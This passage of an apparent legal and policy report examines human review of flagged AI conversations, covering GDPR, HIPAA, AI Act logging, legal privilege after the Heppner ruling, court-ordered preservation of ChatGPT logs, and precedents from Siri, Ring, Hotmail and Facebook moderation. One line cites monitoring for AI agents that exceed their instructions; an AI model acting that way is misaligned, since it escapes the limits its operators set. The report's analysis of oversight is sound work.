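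The clauses come in different versions, and the right one depends on the role each party plays. Anthropic's addendum includes the versions for transfers from a controller to a processor and from one processor to another. If Anthropic is a controller for its safety reviews, it would need the version for transfers between controllers, which the addendum doesn't include. The hospital group's lawyers could easily miss this because the paperwork looks complete.

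The group also needs to know where every reviewer works, including contractors and anyone covering nights and weekends. ConductAtlas could not confirm where Nutun processes data or for which Anthropic products. The answer can also change quickly. *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos* quotes AWS's June 2026 warning that the retained data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". A customer that assessed this transfer in June would have had to reassess it once AWS took over the review.

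### Health data in the United States

If the hospital group were American, the main federal law would be the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to most healthcare providers and health insurers, and to their "business associates", the companies that handle identifiable health information for them. An AI provider that receives a hospital's patient records is normally a business associate, even if it never looks at them.

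The hospital must sign a business associate agreement with the provider before sending it any records. The agreement sets out how the provider may use the records and requires it to protect them, report breaches, and hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the provider must return or destroy the records if feasible. Training employees in HIPAA, as Anthropic does, or signing a general data-processing contract doesn't replace this agreement.

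Under HIPAA, as under the GDPR, what a provider may do with data depends on its purpose, but HIPAA gives the provider more latitude. An agreement may let a business associate use health information for its own "proper management and administration" and to meet its legal responsibilities. A provider could argue that this includes checking for abuse of its service. That argument is plausible for a suspected break-in but less so for research on new classifiers, so the hospital should ensure the agreement states whether the provider's employees may read flagged records and for what reasons.

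The "minimum necessary" rule limits how much reviewers may read. Hospitals and business associates must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the health information that the purpose requires. The rule exempts disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, but safety review isn't treatment. If one page of a patient's record set off the classifier, the reviewer should not open the rest of the record without a reason.

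HIPAA is also clearer than the GDPR about when redacted records stop being protected. A company can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, and small geographic areas, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify the patient. Alternatively, an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small. A business associate may de-identify records only if its agreement permits it. Removing the listed identifiers works well for a table with labelled columns, but an email thread may identify a patient through a phrase like "the mayor's daughter", which a filter for names and dates would miss.

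### Logs and human oversight under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, so they are not normally a reason to store conversations with an assistant that summarises emails. The assistant could become part of a high-risk system if a company used it to rank job applicants, assess whether people qualify for a loan, or decide which emergency patients to treat first.

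Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically. The provider and the company using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the company must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

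Human oversight in this sense is different from human review of flagged conversations. At a bank, the overseer would be an employee who understands how the system scores loan applications and can overrule it. The Act doesn't require anyone at the AI provider to read what applicants wrote.

The 2026 amendments postponed these duties. For uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Until the duties apply, a bank can't cite them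 as a legal obligation to keep logs, though it may have other good reasons to keep them.

Keeping six months of logs may conflict with the GDPR's requirement to keep as little data as possible. The bank can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the record of what happened separate from the content. For each loan decision, it could log the time, the application number, the model version, the score, and whether an employee overruled the decision. The applicant's bank statements can stay in the loan file, under that file's own access rules and deletion date. Some conflict remains, because an investigator may be unable to explain a strange score without the exact text the model received. The bank could keep that text for a random sample of decisions and for any decision that a customer disputes.

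A provider's abuse-monitoring records are a poor substitute for these logs. They contain far more text than the bank needs, and if the provider deletes them after 30 days, they are gone five months too early. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can also interrupt a deletion schedule, because the amendments allow it to order companies under its supervision to retain data that it considers necessary for checking compliance. Contracts that promise deletion after a fixed period should allow for such an order.

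### A worked impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale use of health data. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to people, and choose measures to address them. The controller must also seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one. In its addendum, Anthropic promises reasonable help with these assessments. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* notes that the pending reform would streamline these assessments, but the existing rules apply for now.

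Suppose the Irish hospital group wants to use one of Anthropic's covered models for all its office and clinical paperwork, with 30-day retention and reviewers in the United States. The figures here are invented. Staff and agents hold 20,000 conversations a day, and 40% contain patient data.

At any time, the provider would be storing about 240,000 conversations with patient data. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations and a second automated check forwards 2% of those to human reviewers, the reviewers would read about 146 innocent conversations a year, about 58 of them with patient data. If the second check forwarded 10%, they would read about 730, including about 292 with patient data. Storage therefore exposes many more patients than human review does, although having a person read a conversation is a more certain intrusion than storing it.

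The purpose is legitimate, since the group wants to know about stolen keys and agents that exceed their instructions. But the group can't show that this purpose requires storing every discharge letter. A less capable model without the 30-day rule can write those letters well enough, and most of the benefit of the covered model would come from software projects and contract work.

| Risk | Likelihood | Possible harm | Measure |
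|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the stored conversations | Low | Very serious, for a large number of patients | Keep patient records off the covered model |
| A reviewer reads a patient's record after a false alarm | Almost certain within a year | Usually moderate | Call the group's security contact first, mask names, and show only the flagged passage |
| A reviewer recognises a patient or an employee | Low | Serious for that person | Require reviewers to withdraw from such cases, and log access |
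| An employee faces discipline over a mistaken flag | Low | Serious | Hear the employee's explanation before acting, and check employee-monitoring law |
| The provider suspends the service by mistake | Low | Serious if wards depend on it | Name a contact for disputes, and keep a backup system |

The group approves the covered model for software, contracts and finance, as long as staff remove patients' names from any files they use. It does not approve the model for patient records, but would reconsider if the provider stated its role in each part of the review, signed the matching transfer clauses, and listed health data in the contract. The provider would also have to identify an Article 9 exception that allows its staff to read patient records, or agree that they would not read them.

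Clinical letters go to a less capable model under a zero-retention agreement. This reduces the stored data considerably, but Anthropic's exception for flagged content still applies. Of 20 false flags a day, 8 are on conversations with patient data, so the provider could accumulate about 5,800 of those conversations over two years if it kept them all. The group therefore asks the provider to delete each flagged conversation as soon as the second check or a reviewer has cleared it. If the provider refuses and the group still considers the risk high, the group must consult the Irish regulator under Article 36 before going ahead.

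## Protecting legal privilege, professional secrecy and trade secrets

The lawyers' memo and the bid get most of their protection from rules other than data-protection law, and some of those rules depend on who had access to a document. Even if a reviewer reads the memo, clears the analyst and tells nobody, the group's opponents could argue that the reviewer's access entitles them to see it.

### How a document loses privilege

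In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. A client who voluntarily shares the advice with an outsider generally loses that right. Courts make exceptions for people who help the lawyer give the advice, such as interpreters.

A separate protection, for "work product", covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. It is harder to lose than privilege, because a party usually has to show the material to an opponent or make it likely that an opponent will get it. A memo about the malpractice claims might have both protections, but a memo about the structure of the deal probably has only privilege.

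Irish and English courts are more forgiving, because they let a client show legal advice to someone for a limited purpose and keep it privileged against everyone else. That helps the Irish hospital group, but the group can't be sure that every dispute over the deal will be heard in Dublin.

### The Heppner ruling

The first federal ruling on AI and privilege came from a criminal case in New York. Bradley Heppner, the target of a securities-fraud investigation, used Claude to analyse his legal exposure and possible defences. His lawyers hadn't asked him to do this. According to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, he produced 31 documents that drew on information from his lawyers, and federal agents later seized the documents. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on 10 February 2026 that neither privilege nor work-product protection covered them, and explained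 why in a written opinion a week later.

Heppner had used the consumer version of Claude, and its terms counted against him. Prosecutors argued that he had a diminished expectation of privacy because Anthropic could disclose data to regulators and other third parties. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) lists the lack of confidentiality among the judge's reasons. But better terms would probably not have saved his privilege claim, because Claude is not a lawyer. The judge wrote that this "alone disposes" of the claim, in a passage quoted on Mondaq. Work-product protection also failed, because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work.

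The hospital group's memo differs because it was privileged before anyone gave it to an assistant, so a narrower part of *Heppner* is relevant. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections* reports that the judge also relied on the fact that Heppner had disclosed his lawyers' information to a public AI tool. An opponent could argue that the analyst did the same with the memo.

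Some lawyers warned that any use of generative AI waives privilege. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) calls this an overstatement, since the judge applied ordinary privilege principles to particular facts. Others think the ruling itself is wrong. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that it threatens people's access to legal help and that, under its reasoning, a defendant who used an AI translator could lose privilege. Their example is strong because using a human interpreter would not have that effect.

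Other courts have been more protective. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also from February 2026, a federal court in Michigan protected AI-assisted work product. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the two rulings, which conflict less than their results suggest because work-product protection can survive disclosure to an outsider who isn't an opponent. Gil (2026), in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that a Texas court, unlike the *Heppner* court, held that privilege covered a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. None of these decisions binds courts nationwide.

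### What a business contract could change

*Heppner* and *Warner* both involved individuals acting without a lawyer's direction, and neither court ruled on AI use under an enterprise contract. The hospital group would have a better argument for privilege than Heppner had, because its provider promises confidentiality, doesn't train on its data, and lets only a few people read it. Companies already keep privileged emails on servers run by Microsoft or Google, and courts don't normally treat that as waiving privilege.

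Human review weakens the comparison with email hosting. An opponent could point out that the group agreed to let a stranger read the memo for the provider's own purposes, which had nothing to do with getting legal advice. The group could answer that the reviewer had a duty of confidentiality and that email hosts investigate abuse too. The group's answer seems better, particularly if reviews are rare and logged, but a company shouldn't let an important lawsuit depend on it.

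Several contract terms would strengthen the group's position:

- The provider and its contractors owe a duty of confidentiality that covers flagged content.
- They may read it only to investigate a specific suspicion, and may not use what they learn for anything else.
- Reading it does not waive any privilege. A court need not accept this clause, but it shows what both sides intended.
- A reviewer who recognises legal advice stops and calls the customer. A company that reviews its own flags can give such material to a separate team.

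The group should also keep its most sensitive legal work out of general-purpose assistants, or have its lawyers direct that work. Having lawyers direct it addresses the part of *Heppner* about who asked for the documents, which changing providers would not do.

### Duties that bind the professional

Losing privilege hurts the client in court, but a lawyer can breach a duty of secrecy even if no court case follows. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the existing duty to generative AI. It tells lawyers to find out who will have access to what they enter, starting by reading the tool's terms of use and privacy policy. If the tool learns from its users' input, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion is only advisory, since each state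 sets its own binding rules.

An enterprise contract that forbids training removes the main risk described in the opinion, but a law firm must still find out who can read the files. A firm that checked its provider's terms in May 2026 and never checked again could have missed Anthropic's 30-day rule.

Court orders can be stricter. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes an order that barred the parties from putting discovery material (documents exchanged before trial) into "open-loop" AI tools and required secure, closed ones. Smith works for a company that sells legal software, and the order covers only that case. Even so, a firm under a similar order should ask the judge whether a tool counts as closed if its maker can read flagged content.

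In some countries, breaching professional secrecy is a crime. Section 203 of Germany's Criminal Code punishes doctors, lawyers and other professionals who reveal a client's or patient's secret without authority. Since 2017 it has let them share secrets with outside service providers, but only as far as the service requires, and they must bind the provider to secrecy. A German hospital can probably show that an AI assistant needs a patient's notes to summarise them. It would have more trouble showing that the service requires an employee in another country to read those notes to check for hacking.

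### Whether review endangers trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. US federal law protects it only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the EU's trade-secrets directive similarly requires reasonable steps. The owner can still share the secret under a confidentiality agreement, as companies do when they show designs to suppliers. But the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the right to it.

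A provider's right to read flagged content shouldn't destroy a trade secret if everyone who may read it has a duty of confidentiality. No court seems to have ruled on this exact point yet, but one would probably compare the company's treatment of the assistant with its other precautions. If a manufacturer shows a formula to only five engineers and keeps it off the company network, but lets them paste it into an assistant whose maker uses outside contractors as reviewers, a defendant who stole the formula will argue that the manufacturer didn't treat it as secret. That defence is much weaker if the manufacturer approved the tool, read its terms and blocked employees from entering the formula. Employees' personal accounts are a greater risk than enterprise review because the company has negotiated no terms with the provider.

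A confidentiality clause may end a few years after the contract does, but a manufacturing process can stay secret for decades. Some US courts have held that an owner lost trade secret protection once the recipient's duty of confidentiality expired. The provider should therefore be bound for at least as long as it holds the data and, for trade secrets, for as long as the information remains secret.

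### Deals, and reviewers who work for a competitor

A bank must control who learns of a deal before it is announced. Under EU market-abuse rules, people may pass on inside information only in the normal course of their work, and the Court of Justice has read that exception strictly. Listed companies and their advisers must also each keep a list of the people working for them who have access to such information. If a bank's assistant summarises a takeover plan and one of the provider's reviewers reads the session after it is flagged, that reviewer arguably belongs on the bank's list. The bank may not know the reviewer's name, or even that the review took place. If the share price then jumps before the announcement, investigators will ask who had access, and the bank's list will be incomplete.

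A provider that serves several banks could have rival bids for the same company in stored conversations that one small team can open. Information barriers within each bank separate the staff on each side of a deal, but those barriers don't extend to the provider. Banks also hold confidential reports from their regulators, and US regulators restrict which outsiders may see them.

A reviewer employed by a customer's competitor is a problem even if the reviewer is honest. For example, a software firm might use Claude to build a coding tool that will compete with Anthropic's. If a reviewer reads the design after a false alarm and Anthropic releases something similar a year later, the firm will suspect copying. Anthropic may have had the idea first, but it will struggle to prove that the reviewer told nobody. Both companies would be better off if reviewers had no role in product work and could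 not move into one for some time after reading such a design.

### How a copyright case stopped OpenAI's deletions

A provider can also lose control of the records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers joined. The publishers wanted users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work, but OpenAI kept deleting conversations under its usual policies.

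In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI hadn't said whether it would. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those it had to delete at a user's request or under privacy laws. A few days later, she declined to reconsider. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he accepted the inference that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

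The effect on a business depended on which OpenAI product it had bought. The table combines a list published by OpenAI's chief operating officer (Lightcap, 2025, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*) with the exclusions from a later order to hand over 20 million conversations, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

| Account | Order to preserve (May 2025) | Order to hand over 20 million chats (November 2025) |
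|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT Team, later called Business | Covered | Spared |
| API without zero data retention | Covered | Spared |
| API with zero data retention | Spared | Spared |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Spared | Spared |

The court took two weeks to confirm that the first order didn't apply to enterprise customers. It still applied to customers such as a small clinic on a Team plan or a hospital whose software vendor used the ordinary API.

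OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI stop keeping data it had preserved from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI had to keep the rest and continue preserving data from accounts linked to a list of web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users were. In October 2025, OpenAI said that a small, audited legal and security team controlled the stored data, which dated from April to September.

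### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then settled for 20 million, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. It quoted the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were directly relevant, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

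In its brief, OpenAI (2025) objected that removing names and contact details does not make a conversation harmless. It gave the examples of a user's trading strategy or immigration status, and said the sample included proprietary and even privileged material. The users were not parties to the case and couldn't object.

Judge Stein rejected the objection on 5 January 2026. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that he found the smaller sample and the removal of identifying information protected users well enough. He also found that chats that didn't reproduce articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring the court to choose the least burdensome route. *When Chats Become Evidence* (National Law Review, 2026) adds that the users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. That reasoning applies to a person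 who types a question into ChatGPT, but not to the hospital's patients or lawyers, who never used the assistant.

A protective order limited the publishers' use of the chats. OpenAI said the publishers could search the data but not copy or print anything irrelevant to the case. These limits make a public leak less likely, but they don't help a company once the opposing side's experts have read its secret.

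Judge Wang refused OpenAI's request for the Times's logs, mainly because they weren't relevant to the central issue. According to *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026), the newspaper would have had to check more than 80,000 entries, and the court estimated that the privilege review alone would cost more than $1 million. The Times was in court and could explain what its records contained and what it would cost to check them. A business that relies on a provider to protect its conversations is in a weaker position, because the provider can't check millions of strangers' conversations for privilege in the same way and has less reason to try.

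In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as recently discovered. In July, the publishers asked for sanctions. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". In early November, the publishers were still waiting for the judge to rule on whether to decide the copyright claims without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

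A provider's lawyers may conclude from this that deleting too much is riskier for the provider than keeping too much, though most of its business customers would prefer that it delete too much.

### When a safety log becomes evidence

The May 2025 order required OpenAI to keep its ordinary API logs, which it stores largely to look for abuse, indefinitely and for a purpose unrelated to safety. No publisher could read these logs through the sample of 20 million conversations, but the 30-day limit in OpenAI's policy had little effect for more than four months.

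The same could happen to the records that Anthropic began to require in June 2026. Anthropic has also faced copyright litigation and, according to OpenAI's brief, Anthropic offered music publishers a sample of 5 million records. Before June, Anthropic held few prompts from zero-retention customers that a court could have ordered it to keep. Under the new rule, a judge could have ordered Anthropic to keep the last 30 days of such a customer's work and everything that followed. Axios quotes Anthropic's prediction that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and the risk of such an order is one of their better reasons.

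The hospital group's legal opponents are a more likely threat than a newspaper. If the clinic chain sues in a US court over a failed deal, it can demand the group's relevant AI conversations as it would demand emails. It would normally have to request them from the group rather than from the AI provider, because US law generally stops email and cloud providers from giving customers' messages to private litigants. It is less certain that this law covers AI providers, and it doesn't stop police from obtaining messages with a warrant. *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an August Washington Post report on a growing number of Americans whose chatbot conversations had become public in court.

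Moving the records to the customer's own storage would keep them out of a lawsuit against the provider, but the customer would then find it harder to claim in its own lawsuits that it doesn't have them.

Settled US federal law requires a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit to keep the relevant records, including AI conversations, even if they are due for deletion under its schedule. Much of the other guidance companies receive is advice, not law. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, expect similar orders in future cases and recommend systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. This is sensible, because a company that can't pause deletion selectively may end up keeping everything. But their forecast rests on one case, in which the judge acted after OpenAI failed to answer a question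 for months. Susskind advises lawyers to ask clients, before any dispute arises, which AI tools they use, including meeting notetakers that run unnoticed.

The hospital group should ask its provider to promise, where the law allows, to notify it of any legal demand for the group's data and give it time to object. The group should also agree now on early deletion of cleared flags, because once it expects the clinic chain to sue, deleting the analyst's session could lead to sanctions.

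## Learning from content moderation and voice-assistant review

The promises in a provider's contract protect the hospital group only if the provider's reviewers keep them. AI companies have published very little about how their reviewers behave, so the best evidence comes from other cases where companies had people listen to, watch or read customers' private material. Those customers were consumers who had accepted standard terms, and most of the material was shorter and simpler than an email thread about an acquisition.

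### Contractors who listened to Siri

In July 2019, The Guardian reported that Apple was passing a small share of recordings from Siri, its voice assistant, to contractors around the world. The contractors graded whether the user had activated Siri on purpose, whether Siri could reasonably have helped, and whether its reply was appropriate. They regularly heard people having sex, arranging drug deals and discussing confidential medical matters. Apple's privacy documents for consumers did not say explicitly that anyone might listen.

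Some of the people on these recordings had probably never spoken to Siri. It sometimes activated by accident, and a patient talking to a doctor had no reason to think that a phone in the room was recording. The patients in the hospital group's claims spreadsheet are in much the same position.

Apple said in its defence that contractors heard only 1% of Siri activations, for a few seconds each, and that the recordings were not linked to users' Apple IDs. But a whistleblower quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) said the recordings, which included business deals, came with the user's location, contact details and app data. Both accounts could be true, since a file can include a location and contact details without an Apple ID. The low percentage is not very reassuring, because 1% of a hypothetical 100 million requests would be a million recordings.

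Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019) noted that contractors for Amazon and Google had heard similar information. Google had already stopped keeping Assistant recordings by default in 2018. Apple suspended its review of Siri recordings about a week after The Guardian's report. *Apple Opts Out of Saving Siri Recordings by Default* (Reisinger, 2019) reports that Apple apologised in late August for not "fully living up to our high ideals" and stopped saving recordings by default. From then on, only Apple's own employees would listen to recordings, and only those of users who had opted in.

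The lawsuits took much longer to settle. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over US government charges that it kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, even when parents asked it to delete them. In January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over accidental Siri recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

Opting in works for quality grading because a company can learn what it needs from volunteers, but it would not work for abuse monitoring because attackers wouldn't volunteer. A provider can keep the two separate by grading quality only on conversations customers have offered and opening others only to investigate suspected abuse. If it lets reviewers do both jobs from the same store of conversations, customers can't tell why a conversation was read.

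People also review chatbot conversations. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contract workers who rated conversations with Meta's AI had seen users' names, phone numbers and selfies. Meta said it had strict policies on access to personal data. The contractors rated conversations to improve the product, so they could see this information even when nobody suspected the user of wrongdoing.

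### Ring employees who watched customers

Bringing the work in-house, as Apple did, removes outside contractors, but employees can still misuse their access. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection regulator, sued Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018 and which sells doorbells and cameras that many people use inside their homes. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that before September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos, whether or not their work required it, and that until July 2017 they could also download and share the videos freely.

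Ring prohibited misuse in its employee handbook and in an agreement that employees signed. Even so, between June and August 2017 one employee viewed thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, some of them colleagues, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names like "Master Bedroom". When a co-worker reported him, her supervisor first told her that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after noticing that the man was watching just "pretty girls". Ring then fired him.

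Ring restricted access in stages, mostly after something had gone wrong:

| Date | What happened | What Ring changed |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2017 | An employee spied on at least 81 women | Support agents needed the customer's consent, but hundreds of other employees and contractors kept full access |
| January 2018 | Another employee looked up a colleague by her email address and watched her videos | Engineers needed a business reason, and research used only public videos or those covered by written consent |
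| February 2018 | A contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised route into Ring's systems | The Ukrainian team lost the ability to create such routes |
| May 2018 | An employee told a customer's ex-husband about the customer's recordings | From February 2019, most employees and contractors needed the customer's consent |

According to the FTC, Ring learned of these incidents only because employees happened to report them. It had not monitored access well enough before February 2019 to know how many others there were.

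Ring settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023) summarises the proposed order, under which Ring would pay $5.8 million, adopt new safeguards, and delete any data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. The FTC later sent customers more than $5.6 million in refunds. For an AI company, the deletion could cost far more than the payment, because it might have to scrap a classifier trained on the judgments of reviewers who had no right to read the conversations.

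The supervisor's first reaction shows how anyone who runs a review team can mistake a curious reviewer for a diligent one, since looking at strangers' private material is a reviewer's job. The hospital group should ask its provider how many customer conversations its staff opened last year, how many were opened without a matching flag, and who checks. A provider that can't answer may, like Ring, know little about what its reviewers are doing.

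### Microsoft's search of a Hotmail account

Reviewers can also misuse their access on their employer's behalf. In 2012, Microsoft searched a blogger's account on Hotmail, its own email service, to find out who was leaking its software secrets to the blogger. It traced the leak to Alex Kibkalo, a former Microsoft software architect who had worked in Lebanon. The search became public in March 2014, after Kibkalo's arrest.

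No court had approved the search, but Microsoft's terms of service allowed it to access a user's information to protect its own "rights or property". *Microsoft says it snooped on Hotmail to track leak* (Nakashima, 2014) reports that the company first responded by promising to ask an outside lawyer, a former judge, whether the evidence in future cases would justify a court order. The digital-rights group EFF (2014) pointed out that it had given Microsoft a star for requiring the police to get a warrant before seeing customers' messages, and questioned whether the company would hold itself to the same standard.

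About a week later, Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, announced a stricter policy, though he still maintained that the search had been lawful. If Microsoft suspected a customer of trafficking in property stolen from the company, it would now refer the matter to law enforcement instead of inspecting the customer's private content itself. Microsoft would also write this promise into its terms.

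The later promise is much better for customers because, under the earlier one, Microsoft would still have chosen the lawyer, supplied the facts and carried out the search. However, the 2014 policy covers only investigations of theft from Microsoft.

AI providers have similar conflicts of interest. A provider might suspect a customer of using its model's answers to train a competing model, which providers' terms commonly forbid. Or a law firm might use an assistant to draft a lawsuit against the company that makes it. If a classifier flagged the firm's session, a reviewer could read the other side's legal strategy.

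Business customers could reasonably ask for a version of Microsoft's promise. The provider's staff would need the customer's consent or a court order to read the customer's content when the provider is the suspected victim or the customer's opponent in a dispute. A provider would want an exception for an attack in progress on its own systems. That seems fair because a court might take days to act, whereas a suspected breach of commercial terms can usually wait that long.

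### What reviewing did to Facebook's moderators

Facebook depended on users to report objectionable posts and on thousands of contract workers to check the reports. Some moderators earned $28,800 a year. Selena Scola, one of the contract workers, sued the company in September 2018. According to Alabama Public Radio (2020), her lawyers said the job had exposed her to thousands of graphically violent images and videos. They said touching a computer mouse, entering a cold building or hearing a loud noise could trigger her symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

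Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to a class of content moderators. It denied the allegations and accepted no liability, according to Top Class Actions. Each moderator would get at least $1,000, and Law & Crime reported that the workers' lawyers expected about half of them to qualify for more because of additional mental health problems. The class grew from 11,250 people at the time of the agreement to more than 14,000 when the court gave final approval in 2021, according to Impact Fund's *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*. That averages less than $3,750 each, before legal costs. Facebook also had to improve the review tools to make the work safer and require the contractors' employers to provide sessions with licensed counsellors, according to PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators*.

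Most flagged business conversations are dull compared with what content moderators see, but a hospital's records include photographs of injured children, and a criminal defence firm's files may include videos of a killing. If the hospital group takes over its own reviews, such photographs will go to its security staff, who are used to reading network logs. The group should tell them what they may see before they start, let them decline a case, and pay for counselling.

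Content moderation also shows one way to limit what a reviewer sees. A user's report identifies a particular post, so the moderator can often judge it without opening the rest of the account. When somebody reports a contact on WhatsApp, for example, the company receives at most the last five messages from that contact.

Chatbot review has gone in the other direction, toward giving reviewers more context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that the company's reviewers consider the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI argues that automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it. This is a good argument, since a line from a crime novel can look like a threat on its own. But it justifies reading more only when the flagged passage leaves the intent unclear.

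### When a reviewer reads something alarming

A content moderator can usually finish a case by removing a post, but a reviewer who reads a credible plan to hurt people has to decide whether to tell anyone. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described the company's practice for ChatGPT. When its systems detect users who are planning to harm others, a small trained team reads their conversations and can ban their accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai reported that many people were furious to learn that OpenAI was scanning conversations and might report them to the police.

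OpenAI's reviewers had already faced a decision of this kind in June 2025, when an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The reviewers considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the teenager, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local school, and then herself.

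Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister. She explained that OpenAI had not referred the account in June because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. The company had since relaxed its criteria, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. O'Leary also disclosed that, despite the ban, the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public.

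Victims and their families had filed 37 claims against OpenAI in California by early September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI's leaders vetoed a referral that its safety team had recommended. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety, and denied that Chris Lehane, the executive whom the plaintiffs blame, took part in the original decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

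The province filed its own suit in September, arguing that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack. OpenAI has asked a U.S. court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia's courts (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). No court had tested the allegations when the province sued.

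The conversations are not public, so it is hard to judge whether the reviewers' advice, or the decision not to call, was reasonable in June 2025. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that OpenAI turned down the province's request for them. Some of what looks obvious after a shooting may not have been obvious among the other violent conversations reviewers read that month. But if the safety team did recommend a call, as the plaintiffs allege, human review worked and the failure came afterwards.

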